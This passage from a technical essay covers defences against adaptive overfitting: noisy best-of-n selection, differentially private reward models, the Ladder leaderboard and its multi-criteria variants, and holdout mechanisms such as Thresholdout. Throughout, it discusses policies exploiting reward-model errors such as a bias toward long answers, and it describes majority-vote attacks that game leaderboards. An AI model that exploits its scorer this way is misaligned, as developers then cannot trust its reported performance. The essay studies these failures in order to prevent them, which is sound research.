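Gumbel noise makes the outcome easy to calculate. If g is a noise value, exp(−g/b) behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once a minute on average. For an answer with score r, exp(−(r + g)/b) behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens exp(r/b) times a minute. The highest noisy score corresponds to the shortest wait, and the chance that a given event comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. So

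P(answer i wins) = exp(rᵢ/b) / [exp(r₁/b) + … + exp(rₙ/b)].

This rule is called softmax. With b = 0.25, an answer that scores half a point more than another is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to win.

Changing one comparison moves each score by at most Δ, so it changes the numerator and the denominator each by a factor of at most exp(Δ/b). The probability of choosing any answer therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(2Δ/b) = e^ε, which is the privacy guarantee.

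As n grows, the batch resembles the reference policy more closely, and each answer's probability approaches its reference probability times exp(r/b), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. This is the policy that maximizes the average proxy score minus b times the KL divergence, so the noise scale acts as the constant in a KL penalty. Jain and colleagues show that with Gaussian noise the method instead turns back into ordinary best-of-n as n grows, because the largest noise values lie so close together that small differences in score decide the winner again.

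### When privacy costs nothing extra

Too little noise lets the search exploit the scorer's errors, and too much wastes the information in the scores. Suppose that the errors are Gaussian with a root-mean-square size of s, and compare the method with a target policy whose coverage coefficient is C. For large n, Jain and colleagues bound the shortfall by

b × C + s²/b + s × √C.

The first term is the loss from noise, the second is the loss from exploited errors, and the third is unavoidable. The sum is smallest at b = s/√C, where it equals 3s√C. Apart from the constant, this matches the limit Huang and colleagues proved for any method.

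In the paper's example, s is 0.35, Δ is 0.1 and C is 2. The best noise scale is 0.35/√2, or about 0.25. Privacy requires a scale of at least 0.2/ε, which is no more than 0.25 as long as ε is at least

2 × 0.1 × √2 / 0.35 ≈ 0.8.

Above this threshold, good selection already requires as much noise as privacy does, so privacy requires no extra noise. The developer still has to add noise at the full scale of 0.25. At ε = 8, privacy alone requires a scale of only 0.025, but adding so little noise would raise the middle term from 0.5 to 4.9.

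The bound in this example is weak. At about 1.5 points, it is larger than the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1. It is informative for a reward between 0 and 5, but the number of draws the theorem requires grows exponentially with the range divided by b, and would be in the billions.

Adding noise helps because it makes the method search less hard for high scores. If all answers are equally good, a noise scale of 0.25 keeps the final policy within about 1 nat of the reference policy, roughly the distance best-of-6 would move it. The average error of the chosen answer then stays below about 0.5 however many answers the method draws, while ordinary best-of-1,024 would reach 1.1. This protection covers systematic error as well as sampling error, but a KL penalty with the same constant would give the same protection without any reference to privacy. Adding noise also has the weakness of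 a KL penalty. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that if a developer knows only the scorer's mean squared error, and not that the errors are Gaussian, the loss from exploited errors can be much larger and the simple formula for the threshold no longer holds.

### A more cautious version

The best noise scale depends on C, which a developer can't normally measure. The paper's second algorithm therefore handles caution and privacy separately. It builds on Huang and colleagues' pessimistic selection, which accepts an answer with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds a cutoff. The private version calculates the cutoff from one batch of answers and adds Gaussian noise to it. It then goes through a second batch, adds Gaussian noise to each score, and returns the first answer it accepts.

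A separate parameter, β, now controls caution. With the best β, the shortfall is at most about

3 × √(C × (s² + R × total noise)),

where R is the largest possible reward. If R is 1, s is 0.35 and the total noise is 0.25, this is 1.7 times the bound without noise. The best β still depends on C, so the developer has to tune it on questions with known answers.

The privacy loss depends on how many answers the algorithm examines before it accepts one, which is usually only a few. A developer can add up the actual losses instead of assuming the worst case each time. In a test with batches of 16, this allowed about three times as many questions within a total ε of 50. But an ε of 50 gives hardly any protection, because it would let a single comparison change the probability of a result by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

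### Effects on accuracy

Jain and colleagues tested both methods with three small language models, four reward models and three sets of questions, drawing up to 4,096 answers per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy when Gemma-2-2B-Instruct chose among 4,096 answers.

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: noisy best-of-n | GSM8K: noisy pessimistic | MATH-500: best-of-n | MATH-500: noisy best-of-n | MATH-500: noisy pessimistic |
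|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −6.5 | +5.9 | +6.8 | +1.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| GEMMA-RM | +0.8 | +11.0 | +11.8 | +7.4 | +3.1 | +5.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | +16.7 | +21.5 | +25.7 | +20.5 | +7.5 | +14.0 |
| ARMO-RM | +3.4 | +7.7 | +14.2 | +17.8 | +9.3 | +15.0 |

Noise helped with every reward model on GSM8K and hurt with every one on MATH-500. Across all 36 combinations of language model, reward model and question set, noisy best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n in 15, and the noisy pessimistic method beat it in 24. The comparison favors the new methods because it fixes n at 4,096, which is often past the point where ordinary best-of-n does best. On open-ended prompts, where ordinary best-of-n showed no decline, adding noise lowered its win rate by 1 to 4 points according to a gold scorer.

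Jain and colleagues also tested the pessimistic method without noise, and it did better than the noisy version in 32 of the 36 combinations. With ARMO-RM on GSM8K, it gained 23.2% without noise and 14.2% with it. Most of the improvement over best-of-n therefore comes from pessimism, and adding noise usually reduces it. They also chose the noise scale that gave noisy best-of-n the best accuracy on held-out questions, not one that met a privacy target, so the results don't show that strong privacy is possible with little loss of accuracy.

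### A run of 76,800 queries

The noise described so far protects the preference data for a single choice. Each further choice reveals a little more about the data, and these privacy losses add up. In their math experiments, Lyu and colleagues scored 76,800 answers in each training run. Suppose a search makes that many private selections, with Δ = 0.1 and a total ε of 1.

Simple addition allows each selection an ε of 1/76,800, which means a noise scale of about 15,000. Advanced composition, which uses the same random-walk argument as the test-set bounds, does better. If the guarantee may fail with a probability of δ = 10⁻⁶, each selection can have an ε of about

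1 / √(2 × 76,800 × ln 10⁶) ≈ 0.0007.

The noise scale is then about 290, or 300 with a small correction that this formula leaves out.

Softmax selection leaks less than this general theorem assumes. When one comparison changes, the log ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one varies by at most ε across answers, while a general private method allows 2ε. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) uses this property to tighten the bound on total leakage. The noise scale for the 76,800 selections falls to about 150 with the accounting rules in *Privacy-preserving Inference of Group Mean Difference in Zero-inflated Right Skewed Data* (2023).

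That is still far too much noise. If the scores span four points, the best answer in a batch is only exp(4/150), or 1.03, times as likely to be selected as the worst. Reinforcement learning uses every score rather than only selecting a winner, and the same protection would require Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 150 on each score. Even the average of all 76,800 noisy scores would typically be off by half a point. At a noise scale of 0.25, which is small enough to be useful, a total ε of 10 would allow only about 17 selections.

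These figures hold for any search, including one designed to extract the training data. Ordinary training might overfit only slightly with much less noise, but the privacy theorems can't be used to confirm this.

### How far one comparison can move a score

For a noise scale of 0.25 to cover the whole run, Δ would have to be about 0.00017 instead of 0.1. In a simple Bradley-Terry fit to two evenly matched answers, reversing one comparison changes the score difference by that little only if they have been compared about 24,000 times.

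Nobody has a useful bound of this kind for an ordinary neural reward model. Δ has to cover every prompt, answer and possible training set, including sets in which a single comparison decides how the model scores an unusual answer. Influence functions estimate the effect of a comparison in one actual dataset, so they can't supply a worst case. There is a bound for a linear scorer trained with a penalty on large weights. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, the penalty is 0.005 times the squared length of the weight vector, and there are 32,000 comparisons, then Δ is at most 0.0125. The run would still need a noise scale of about 19, which is too much.

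Jain and colleagues instead set Δ to the full range of the scores, because a single comparison can't move a score outside a fixed range. This is safe, but it limits how strongly selection can favor better answers. The best answer can then be at most exp(ε/2) times as likely to win as the worst, or 1.65 times at ε = 1. For ARMO-RM, the paper's figures imply a range of about 0.39, so a noise scale of 1 gives an ε of 0.78 per selection, and a scale of 0.1 gives 7.8.

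### Training the reward model privately

Another approach is to pay for privacy once, during the training of the reward model. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, do this with a standard method called DP-SGD, which changes each training step as follows:

1. Calculate separately how each comparison in the batch would change the model's weights.
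2. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed limit.
3. Average the changes, add Gaussian noise in proportion to the limit, and update the weights.

The limit restricts how much each comparison can influence any step, so the method needs no bound on Δ. The privacy loss adds up over the training steps, but the developer knows in advance how many there will be. An optimizer can then make a million adaptive queries to the finished model without further privacy loss, provided it never goes back to the comparisons, because anything computed from private results is also private.

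Cho and Sun add noise to the reward model rather than to the policy because limiting the size of each change does less damage to the reward model. They freeze a language model and train only a linear layer on top of it. The change from each comparison is then a number between 0 and 1 times the difference between the two answers' features, so it can't be very large. The corresponding change to a policy involves dividing by an answer's probability, so it can be enormous when that probability is tiny.

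Their theory suggests that privacy should cost little with enough data. With M comparisons, d features and a fixed KL penalty, the policy's shortfall is on the order of

d/M + d/(M²ε²),

ignoring logarithms. The second term is the cost of privacy. For M = 32,000 and ε = 0.5 it is 1/8,000 of the first, although the constants could change the comparison. Cho and Sun also prove that, over a wide range of M, no private method can do better apart from logarithms. The result assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the features, and that the policy never raises any answer's probability by more than a fixed factor. The first assumption leaves out most kinds of systematic error, and the second excludes the strongest optimization.

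### What a private reward model guarantees

With a private reward model, changing one comparison in the training data changes the probability of any final answer or policy by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from the small allowance δ. This bound holds however many queries the optimizer makes. In the earlier example, a single lucky win made the optimizer choose the bad answer C. With private training at ε = 0.5, such a win can raise the probability of choosing C by a factor of at most 1.65.

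The protection is weaker against chance results that depend on several comparisons. If bulleted answers won 26 of 40 comparisons by luck, six of those wins would have to be reversed to produce a tie. At ε = 0.5, six changes can alter a probability by a factor of up to e³, or about 20.

Privacy also limits overfitting on average, by the same argument as for test sets. The expected rate at which a policy's implicit scores agree with the annotators' choices can be at most e^ε − 1 higher on the training comparisons than on new comparisons of the same kind, again ignoring δ. At ε = 0.5, the strictest setting that Cho and Sun tried with a language model, this allows a gap of 65 percentage points. A sharper calculation lowers the limit to 24 points, which is still too loose to be useful. Actual overfitting may be much smaller than these limits. But even a tight limit would apply only to averages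 over comparisons, and wouldn't guarantee that any particular answer's score was right.

Private training does not remove systematic errors. A bias toward long answers shows up in thousands of comparisons, so the reward model will learn it almost as well as it would without noise. It is more likely to miss what only a few comparisons show, such as how to handle a rare kind of dangerous request.

Private training also introduces a new error, because its noise stays in the weights instead of changing with each query. An adaptive search can exploit that noise like any other flaw in the scorer. The privacy guarantee doesn't prevent this, because the noise contains no information about the comparisons.

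### The cost in accuracy

Cho and Sun trained their private reward model on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset and tested it on 8,000 others. It matched the annotators' choices on 58.9% of the test pairs at ε = 0.5, 59.4% at ε = 1 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two methods that trained the policy privately reached 52% to 53%, but this test used the policies' own probabilities as scores, a slightly different measure. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point when ε quadrupled, so the frozen language model may have limited the results more than the noise did.

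Cho and Sun's main results don't include the same reward model trained without privacy. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a linear reward model reached 66% on Anthropic's data and a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 reached 62%. The setup was different, so the gap of up to seven points is only a rough guide to how much privacy reduces accuracy. Cho and Sun also didn't test whether their scorer holds up better under strong optimization, which is the main question for adaptive search.

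Many other methods protect only the annotator's choice and treat the prompt and answers as public. The simplest is randomized response, which *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses in part of its theory. Randomized response reverses each choice with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), and the training then corrects for the known reversal rate. At ε = 1, it reverses 27% of the choices, and for evenly matched answers a developer needs about 4.7 times as many comparisons to get the same precision. At ε = 0.1, it reverses 47.5%, and the developer needs about 400 times as many.

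Noise also lowers performance in practice. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model trained with privatized choices had a win rate of 53.0% at ε = 0.1, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2. Ordinary DPO reached 70.4%, though some of that gap may come from the difference in training method.

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, limit the loss of quality by adding less noise. Reversing an annotator's choice changes the DPO update along only one direction, which is determined by the text, so they randomize the update only in that direction. They report no notable loss of quality in models with up to 32 billion parameters. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) likewise finds that protecting only the choices balances privacy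 and quality better than DP-SGD does.

This less demanding protection also guarantees less about overfitting. It limits how much a model can depend on chance in the annotators' choices, but not how much it can depend on which prompts and answers happened to be in the dataset.

Differential privacy can also protect the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which a policy might otherwise memorize. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that private training at ε = 8 raised accuracy by 2.5 points on MATH and 3.6 on GSM8K, while the same training without the reward signal had no clear effect. The policy therefore still learned from the reward despite the noise, but at ε = 8 the simple bound on overfitting is too loose to guarantee anything.

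Protecting one comparison at a time may not be enough, because each annotator usually supplies many. A small group can supply most of the data, as happened to Bai and colleagues at one stage. A scorer could learn one person's habits even if it hardly depended on any single comparison. To protect a person who makes m comparisons, randomized response has to divide ε by m. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) show that the error then grows with the square root of m when m is large, so extra comparisons from the same people make the scorer worse. With ε = 1 and 100 comparisons per person, randomized response reverses 49.75% of the choices, and the estimate is about nine times less precise than with one comparison per person. The method Zhang, Lei and colleagues propose averages each person's influence on the weights before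 adding noise, so that more comparisons per person reduce the error.

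## Reporting only clear improvements

A test set can also stay reliable through heavy reuse, without added noise, if its owner publishes a score only when a model clearly beats the previous best. Submitters then learn almost nothing about the hidden examples from most submissions. This works well for choosing among checkpoints or programs by a single score. It offers much less protection when users can rank models in many different ways, and it doesn't suit reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every answer.

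### Counting the possible histories

Suppose that an analyst follows a fixed strategy, so the answers received so far completely determine the next question. If all the answers together could have come out in only M ways, the analyst can end up with at most M different models. In effect, the analyst has picked from a list of M models that was complete before anyone looked at the data. Hoeffding's inequality applies to every model on that list, so the final model's test score is within ε of its true accuracy with probability at least 1 − β if

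n ≥ ln(2M/β) / (2ε²).

This is the formula for fixed queries, with M in place of k. Dwork and colleagues frame the argument in terms of description length, because writing down the answers takes log₂ M bits. The argument also covers analysts who make random choices, since it holds for every possible outcome of those choices.

Short answers alone don't make M small. If each of k queries returns only "better" or "worse", there are still 2ᵏ possible histories. For 1,000 such answers, with ε = 0.02 and β = 0.05, the formula requires about 871,000 examples, compared with 13,200 for 1,000 fixed queries. The majority-vote attack works with one-bit answers because it uses only whether each random list scored at least 50%. With 1,000 lists, it produces a false gain of more than 2 points unless the test set has at least 127,000 labels.

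M is much smaller when one of the two answers is rare. In a method that Dwork and colleagues call SparseValidate, the analyst asks yes/no questions about the holdout, such as whether a model's accuracy there is more than two points below its training accuracy. The method stops answering after B "yes" answers. The list of questions that got a "yes" determines the whole history, so k questions allow at most kᴮ histories. With 1,000 questions and B = 10, there are at most 10³⁰ histories instead of about 10³⁰¹, and 91,000 examples are enough. A million questions with the same limit would need only 177,000.

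### The Ladder

The Ladder, the leaderboard algorithm by Blum and Hardt, uses a fixed step η and works as follows:

1. Start with a record of zero.
2. Calculate each submission's accuracy on the hidden test set.
3. If the accuracy beats the record by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new record.
4. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

If the step is one percentage point and the record is 70%, a competitor whose model scores 70.8% sees only the old 70%. A model that scores 71.3% sets a new record of 71%.

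Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the record can rise only about 1/η times. Listing which submissions set records, and what the new records were, describes the whole history. Blum and Hardt use this to show that k submissions allow at most

M = (4k/η)^(1/η + 2)

histories. For a million submissions and a step of one point, ln M is about 2,020, compared with 693,000 for a million yes/no answers. About 10 million test examples would then keep the record within 2 points of the best true accuracy so far, allowing one point for the step and one for sampling error. A billion submissions would require only about 14 million.

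A smaller step makes the record more precise but allows more records and therefore more histories. The blog post *the ladder mechanism for ml competitions* explains how to balance the two. Sampling error is roughly √(ln M / n), and ln M is roughly proportional to 1/η. Setting the sampling error equal to η gives an error on the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times as many for models chosen in advance. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if competitors ignore the feedback. The Ladder avoids the limit of about n² adaptive queries because it guarantees an accurate score only for the best model so far.

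For test sets of ordinary size, the guarantee is weak. With 4,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, even the best choice of step only limits the error to about 22 points. The algorithm did far better when Blum and Hardt attacked it on 4,000 random labels. They adapted the majority vote to the Ladder by combining only the lists that had set records. The final score was off by no more than the score of the luckiest of k random lists. Each record makes the next one harder to reach, so the attacker gets only about log k useful scores.

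In that test they used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step. A submission has to beat the record holder by one standard error of the difference between them, calculated question by question. For the two 70%-accurate models in the earlier example, the required lead is 2 points if their errors are independent and 0.7 points if the models are very similar. A model that is no better would have roughly a 15% chance of passing one comparison if its developer had seen no earlier feedback. Blum and Hardt call the rule a heuristic for two reasons. Later submissions may depend on the test set through earlier feedback, which makes the 15% figure unreliable, and the algorithm doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. When they applied it to the photo-quality competition on Kaggle, the top ten barely changed. The models in fifth to seventh place changed order on the public leaderboard, and those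 in sixth and eighth swapped on the private one.

### A noisy version, and competitors with several accounts

The scores the Ladder publishes are nearly exact, which attackers can exploit. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy questions. The attacker gets these wrong at first and corrects a few more with each submission, while guessing the remaining answers at random. Every submission then sets a record, so the Ladder publishes a score that reveals how well each set of guesses did.

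With a step of η, the attacker can collect about 1/η scores this way. Combining them by majority vote produces a false gain on the order of √(1/(ηn)). A larger step reduces this gain but makes the record less precise, and the two errors are equal at about n^(−1/3). Hardt proves that no algorithm that publishes nearly exact scores can improve on this rate.

Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise to both the comparison with the record and the published score. Its error shrinks as n^(−2/5), ignoring logarithms, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many examples, compared with eight times as many for the original Ladder. In his simulations, noise about three times as large as the sampling error of one score mostly neutralized the majority-vote attack. With 4,000 labels, that noise would be about 2.4 points, enough to hide many real improvements.

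The Ladder also assumes that each competitor has only one record to beat. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a competitor with m accounts raises the required number of examples to about m/ε³, ignoring logarithms. Automated searches can create the same problem by accident, since a hundred parallel searches that keep separate records and then share what they learned are like one competitor with a hundred accounts. Using a single record for all the searches would avoid this.

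### When users rank models in different ways

Many benchmarks report several scores for each model, such as its accuracy on different tasks, its safety and its cost. Users value these differently, so a model with a mediocre average may still be the best choice for someone. Allouah and Duchi study leaderboards where users choose their own weights for the criteria and see the best weighted score so far.

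If the weights never change, this is the ordinary single-score problem for any number of criteria, and the required sample grows as log k. If users may choose any weights, the sample still grows as log k for a fixed number of criteria, but the multiplier can grow exponentially with that number. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times log k, the required sample grows as √k, the same rate as if the leaderboard had to answer every adaptive query accurately.

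The reason is that more models can set records. In Allouah and Duchi's example, three models arrive in order, and lower scores are better:

| Model | First criterion | Second criterion | Equal weights | Second criterion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, B beats A by 0.1, but C sets no record. If users may also look at the second criterion alone, C beats both earlier models by at least 0.3, and the leaderboard has to report that improvement.

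Frontier capacity is the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each new model beats all earlier ones by at least a margin γ under some permitted weighting of the criteria. With only one permitted weighting, the capacity is about 1/γ, the same as the Ladder's limit on records. If users can look at only one criterion at a time, the capacity is 101 for ten criteria and a margin of 0.1. With arbitrary weights, capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For 36 criteria, Allouah and Duchi constructed a sequence of 4,096 models, each of which beats all earlier ones by at least two percentage points under some weighting.

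An attacker can use such a sequence to ask almost anything about the hidden data. The attacker shifts each model's scores slightly, by an amount that depends on the answer to a chosen question. The shift is too small to change which model wins, so the published best score is a known number plus the shift, which reveals the answer. The attacker thus gets one adaptive question answered for each model in the sequence, and the √k lower bound applies. In a simulation with 2,000 test examples, Allouah and Duchi used the 36-criterion sequence to reveal which of 4,095 random predictors had been lucky. The resulting error was more than four times as large as with one fixed weighting.

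Publishing only the winner's name doesn't solve the problem. The attacker can submit two versions of a model, one shifted by the unknown answer and the other by a known threshold. The winner shows whether the answer is above or below the threshold, and a few more pairs narrow down the answer. The required sample still grows as √k when there are enough criteria, even if the weightings are fixed in advance.

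A Ladder for several criteria must check whether a new model would be the best under any permitted weighting, not just the one a user has requested. Otherwise it might discard a model that another user needs. Allouah and Duchi's Frontier Ladder does this and adds noise to both the comparisons and the scores it keeps. With d criteria and arbitrary weights, its guarantee for error ε requires a sample size that grows as 1/ε^(2 + d/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error with ten criteria would take 128 times as much data, although a better method might need less.

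### Tests on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also tested their earlier random-router attack on four language model benchmarks to measure how much the extra feedback helps it. With multi-criteria feedback, the leaderboard published a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. With single-score feedback, it published a router's overall average only if that average set a new record. The attacker submitted up to 2,048 routers on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks.

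A final router counted as a false winner if it ranked first on the reused questions but not on a held-out set. The table gives the average number of random routers whose scores the leaderboard published and the share of 250 trials that ended with a false winner.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Scores published, multi-criteria | Scores published, single score | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score |
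|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,018 | 2.2 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 529 | 2.3 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 12,964 | 0.008 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,787 | 1.8 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities with multi-criteria feedback, the average rank was 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the held-out ones.

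This leaderboard had no minimum step and published even the smallest improvement, so the 48.5% for a single score isn't clear evidence that the Ladder fails. The attacker also saw only about two records on most benchmarks. Many of the false winners probably came from picking the luckiest of thousands of candidates on a small test set, which doesn't require adaptivity. LiveBench, which had the highest rate of false winners, had only 204 reused questions.

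Requiring a clear lead made a large difference. On HELM Capabilities, a minimum improvement of half a percentage point cut the false-winner rate to 8.4% with a single score but only to 66.8% with several criteria. Larger minimums lowered the rates further, but when they were too large, the leaderboard also withheld real improvements and published less accurate scores.

### Checkpoints, programs and training

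Checkpoint selection is close to the problem that the Ladder solves, and Hardt counts hyperparameter tuning and early stopping as examples of that problem. Suppose a developer compares checkpoints by their average proxy score on 1,000 validation prompts, and the difference between two checkpoints' scores on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1 point. The version of the Ladder that sets its own step would report a new best checkpoint only if its average was at least 0.03 points higher. The developer couldn't base the next training run on smaller differences, many of which would be due to chance in this set of prompts.

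The rule also suits hill climbing, in which a search edits a prompt or program and keeps the edit only if the score improves. However, the rule hides near misses. Two edits that each improve the program by half a step would both fail if tried separately, even though they might pass together.

In both uses, the Ladder protects only against sampling error, so a checkpoint that exploits the scorer's bias toward long answers can still set a new record.

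The description-length argument gives the scorer's preference data only limited protection. Unlike the privacy methods, it doesn't require a limit on how far one comparison can move a score, but it multiplies the risk of a serious error by M. If sampling error has a one-in-a-million chance of badly distorting the average score of a given policy chosen in advance, keeping the overall risk below 5% allows 50,000 histories, or only 15 yes/no answers. For policies that give rare answers, the initial risk can be several percent, which leaves no room for adaptive feedback.

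Reinforcement learning can't work with so little feedback, because it learns from differences between ordinary answers as well as from new best scores. With a step of 5% of the score range, the Ladder would publish at most about 20 new scores in a whole run, compared with up to about 205,000 preference scores in the DeepSeek training. A developer can still apply the Ladder to checkpoints from such a run, but this doesn't limit what the policy learns from its training scores.

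Whether a rubric counts as one score or many depends on what feedback the optimizer receives. A rubric with 30 criteria and fixed weights gives a single score, so an ordinary Ladder is enough to protect checkpoint selection. If the developer also looks at the result for each criterion, or changes the weights when answers become too long, a checkpoint that did not stand out before may become the best. Choosing from a short list of weightings limits this effect. With five weightings and a margin of 0.05, frontier capacity is at most 101, however many criteria the rubric has.

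### Coarse rewards

A less drastic way to hide small differences is to make the reward coarser by rounding it, capping it, or replacing it with a pass or fail. The optimizer still gets feedback on every answer, so the number of possible feedback histories remains enormous. A run with 76,800 pass/fail verdicts has 2^76,800 possible histories.

An optimizer can detect small differences despite rounding by averaging over many answers. Suppose that a policy's scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the reward is 1 for scores above 0.50 and 0 otherwise. Raising the mean by 0.01 increases the pass rate from 50% to 54%, which is easy to detect with a few thousand answers. Blum and Hardt similarly prove that their majority-vote attack on leaderboards still works when scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

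Experiments confirm that pass/fail rewards don't prevent over-optimization. Lyu and colleagues used judges in their math experiments that answered only right or wrong, and Mahmoud and colleagues used rubric judges that could only mark each criterion as met or unmet. Models exploited both kinds of judge. Neither team trained the same model on a finer-grained version of the same scores, so their results don't show whether coarse rewards slowed the exploitation.

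Capping the reward has a clearer theoretical benefit when a few errors are enormous. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy could raise its average error by 10 points if 1% of its answers had errors above 1,000. If the reward were limited to between 0 and 5, the same policy could gain at most 0.05 points from those answers. Bounded errors are also sub-Gaussian, so a KL penalty would again limit them.

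A threshold can also keep a search from going too far, if it is set at the right level. In the linear example with a hidden penalty, the gain in true reward peaks at 1.2, when the proxy score has risen by 5 points, and then declines. Suppose the developer gives a reward of 1 to answers that score at least 5 points above the original average, and 0 to the rest. Individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.4, so only half of the policy's answers pass at the peak, and training continues beyond it. The gain in true reward falls to 1.0 when 93% of answers pass, and to about 0.7 when 99% pass.

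By then, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no failures. An algorithm that compares answers within a group gets no signal from those groups, so training slows before true reward falls below its starting value. With a threshold of 10 points, however, true reward would already have fallen back to its starting value when half of the answers passed, and it would keep falling. To choose the threshold well, the developer needs some measure of true reward other than the scorer.

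## Keeping a second scorer in reserve

A developer can also hold some data back, let the search use the rest, and consult the reserve only to check results. For test sets, this allows very many adaptive queries as long as few of them overfit. For reward models, the reserve would be a second scorer. It can expose errors caused by the first scorer's particular training data, but not errors that both scorers make, and it becomes less reliable as its results influence the search.

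### Thresholdout

The reusable holdout that Dwork and colleagues built in 2015 is an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can examine the training set in any way but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm, whose owner sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget. A query is again a function that gives each example a number from 0 to 1. For each query, the algorithm does the following:

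1. Calculate the query's average on the training set and its average on the holdout.
2. Add random noise to the threshold.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the noisy threshold, return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout average with noise added, and subtract one from the budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model is 74% accurate on the training set and 73% on the holdout, the analyst receives 74%. If the next model is 80% accurate on the training set but still 73% on the holdout, the analyst receives a figure close to 73%, and the budget falls by one.

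The first reply reveals almost nothing about the holdout. The analyst already knew the training accuracy and learns only that the holdout accuracy is close to it, as expected of a model that hasn't overfit. The second reply contains information about the holdout examples that later queries could exploit, so it must count against the budget. The noise in the threshold prevents any single example from determining which kind of reply the analyst gets.

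Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every reply is within a chosen error τ of the population average until the budget runs out. Only queries whose training average is wrong by more than τ/2 use up the budget. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, and the budget can grow almost as fast as the square of that size.

The theorem's constants are so large that 1,000 queries, with a budget of 10 and an error of 4 points, require about 108 million holdout examples. SparseValidate needs only about 91,000 for the same number of queries, even at an error of 2 points, but it only flags queries that overfit and doesn't supply corrected values. The team did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and its own experiment used values that don't meet the proof's requirements.

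### An experiment with random labels

That experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each had 10,000 attributes and a label, all random and unrelated, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least 0.01 in each. About 500 attributes would pass this check by chance. The analyst then predicted the label from the sum of the selected attributes, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation.

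With 500 attributes, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both the training set and the holdout. The problem didn't show up on the holdout because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes. The chosen attributes' slight chance correlations with the holdout labels added up, as in the majority-vote attack.

The team repeated the procedure using Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04. An attribute's correlations with the label in the training and holdout sets typically differ by only about 0.014, so Thresholdout would usually return the training value, and the holdout had little influence on the selection. The holdout could therefore still be used to test the final classifier, and Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of its accuracy. In a second version, 20 attributes had a weak real relationship to the label, enough for a classifier using only those 20 to be about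 61% accurate. Thresholdout did not prevent the analyst from using this relationship to find a good classifier.

### The Generic Holdout

Thresholdout works best when most of the analyst's ideas hold up. A search that proposes thousands of bad candidates and a few good ones would soon exhaust its budget. For such searches, *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) limits the number of passes instead of failures. Its method reveals only whether a hypothesis passed a test on the holdout, and it stops after k hypotheses have passed. Failures are expected, so they reveal little.

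If a false hypothesis chosen in advance would pass with probability at most p, the chance of accepting any false one among s adaptive proposals is at most

sᵏ × p.

Suppose a search proposes 1,000 programs and stops after three have passed. To keep the overall risk below 5%, p must be at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If a program passes only when its holdout accuracy is at least 2 points above the level it has to beat, about 30,000 examples are enough to keep p that low. A million proposals would require about 56,000.

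The search must not receive information about how close a failed candidate came to passing, because it could use it to combine many weak candidates into one that passes by luck. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small holdout to measure how good the accepted candidates are.

### Two reward models with a gate

A developer could apply the same idea to reward models by splitting the preference comparisons randomly in half and training scorer A on one half and scorer B on the other. The search would query a gate program, which would return A's score unless that score exceeded B's by more than a noisy threshold. In that case, the gate would return B's score with noise added and use one unit of the budget. This corresponds to a one-sided version of Thresholdout that Dwork and colleagues describe for cases where only overestimates matter.

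The two scorers first need a common scale, because only differences between a scorer's Bradley-Terry scores have meaning, so two equally good scorers might be 3 points apart on every answer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two answers' scores in each comparison toward zero.

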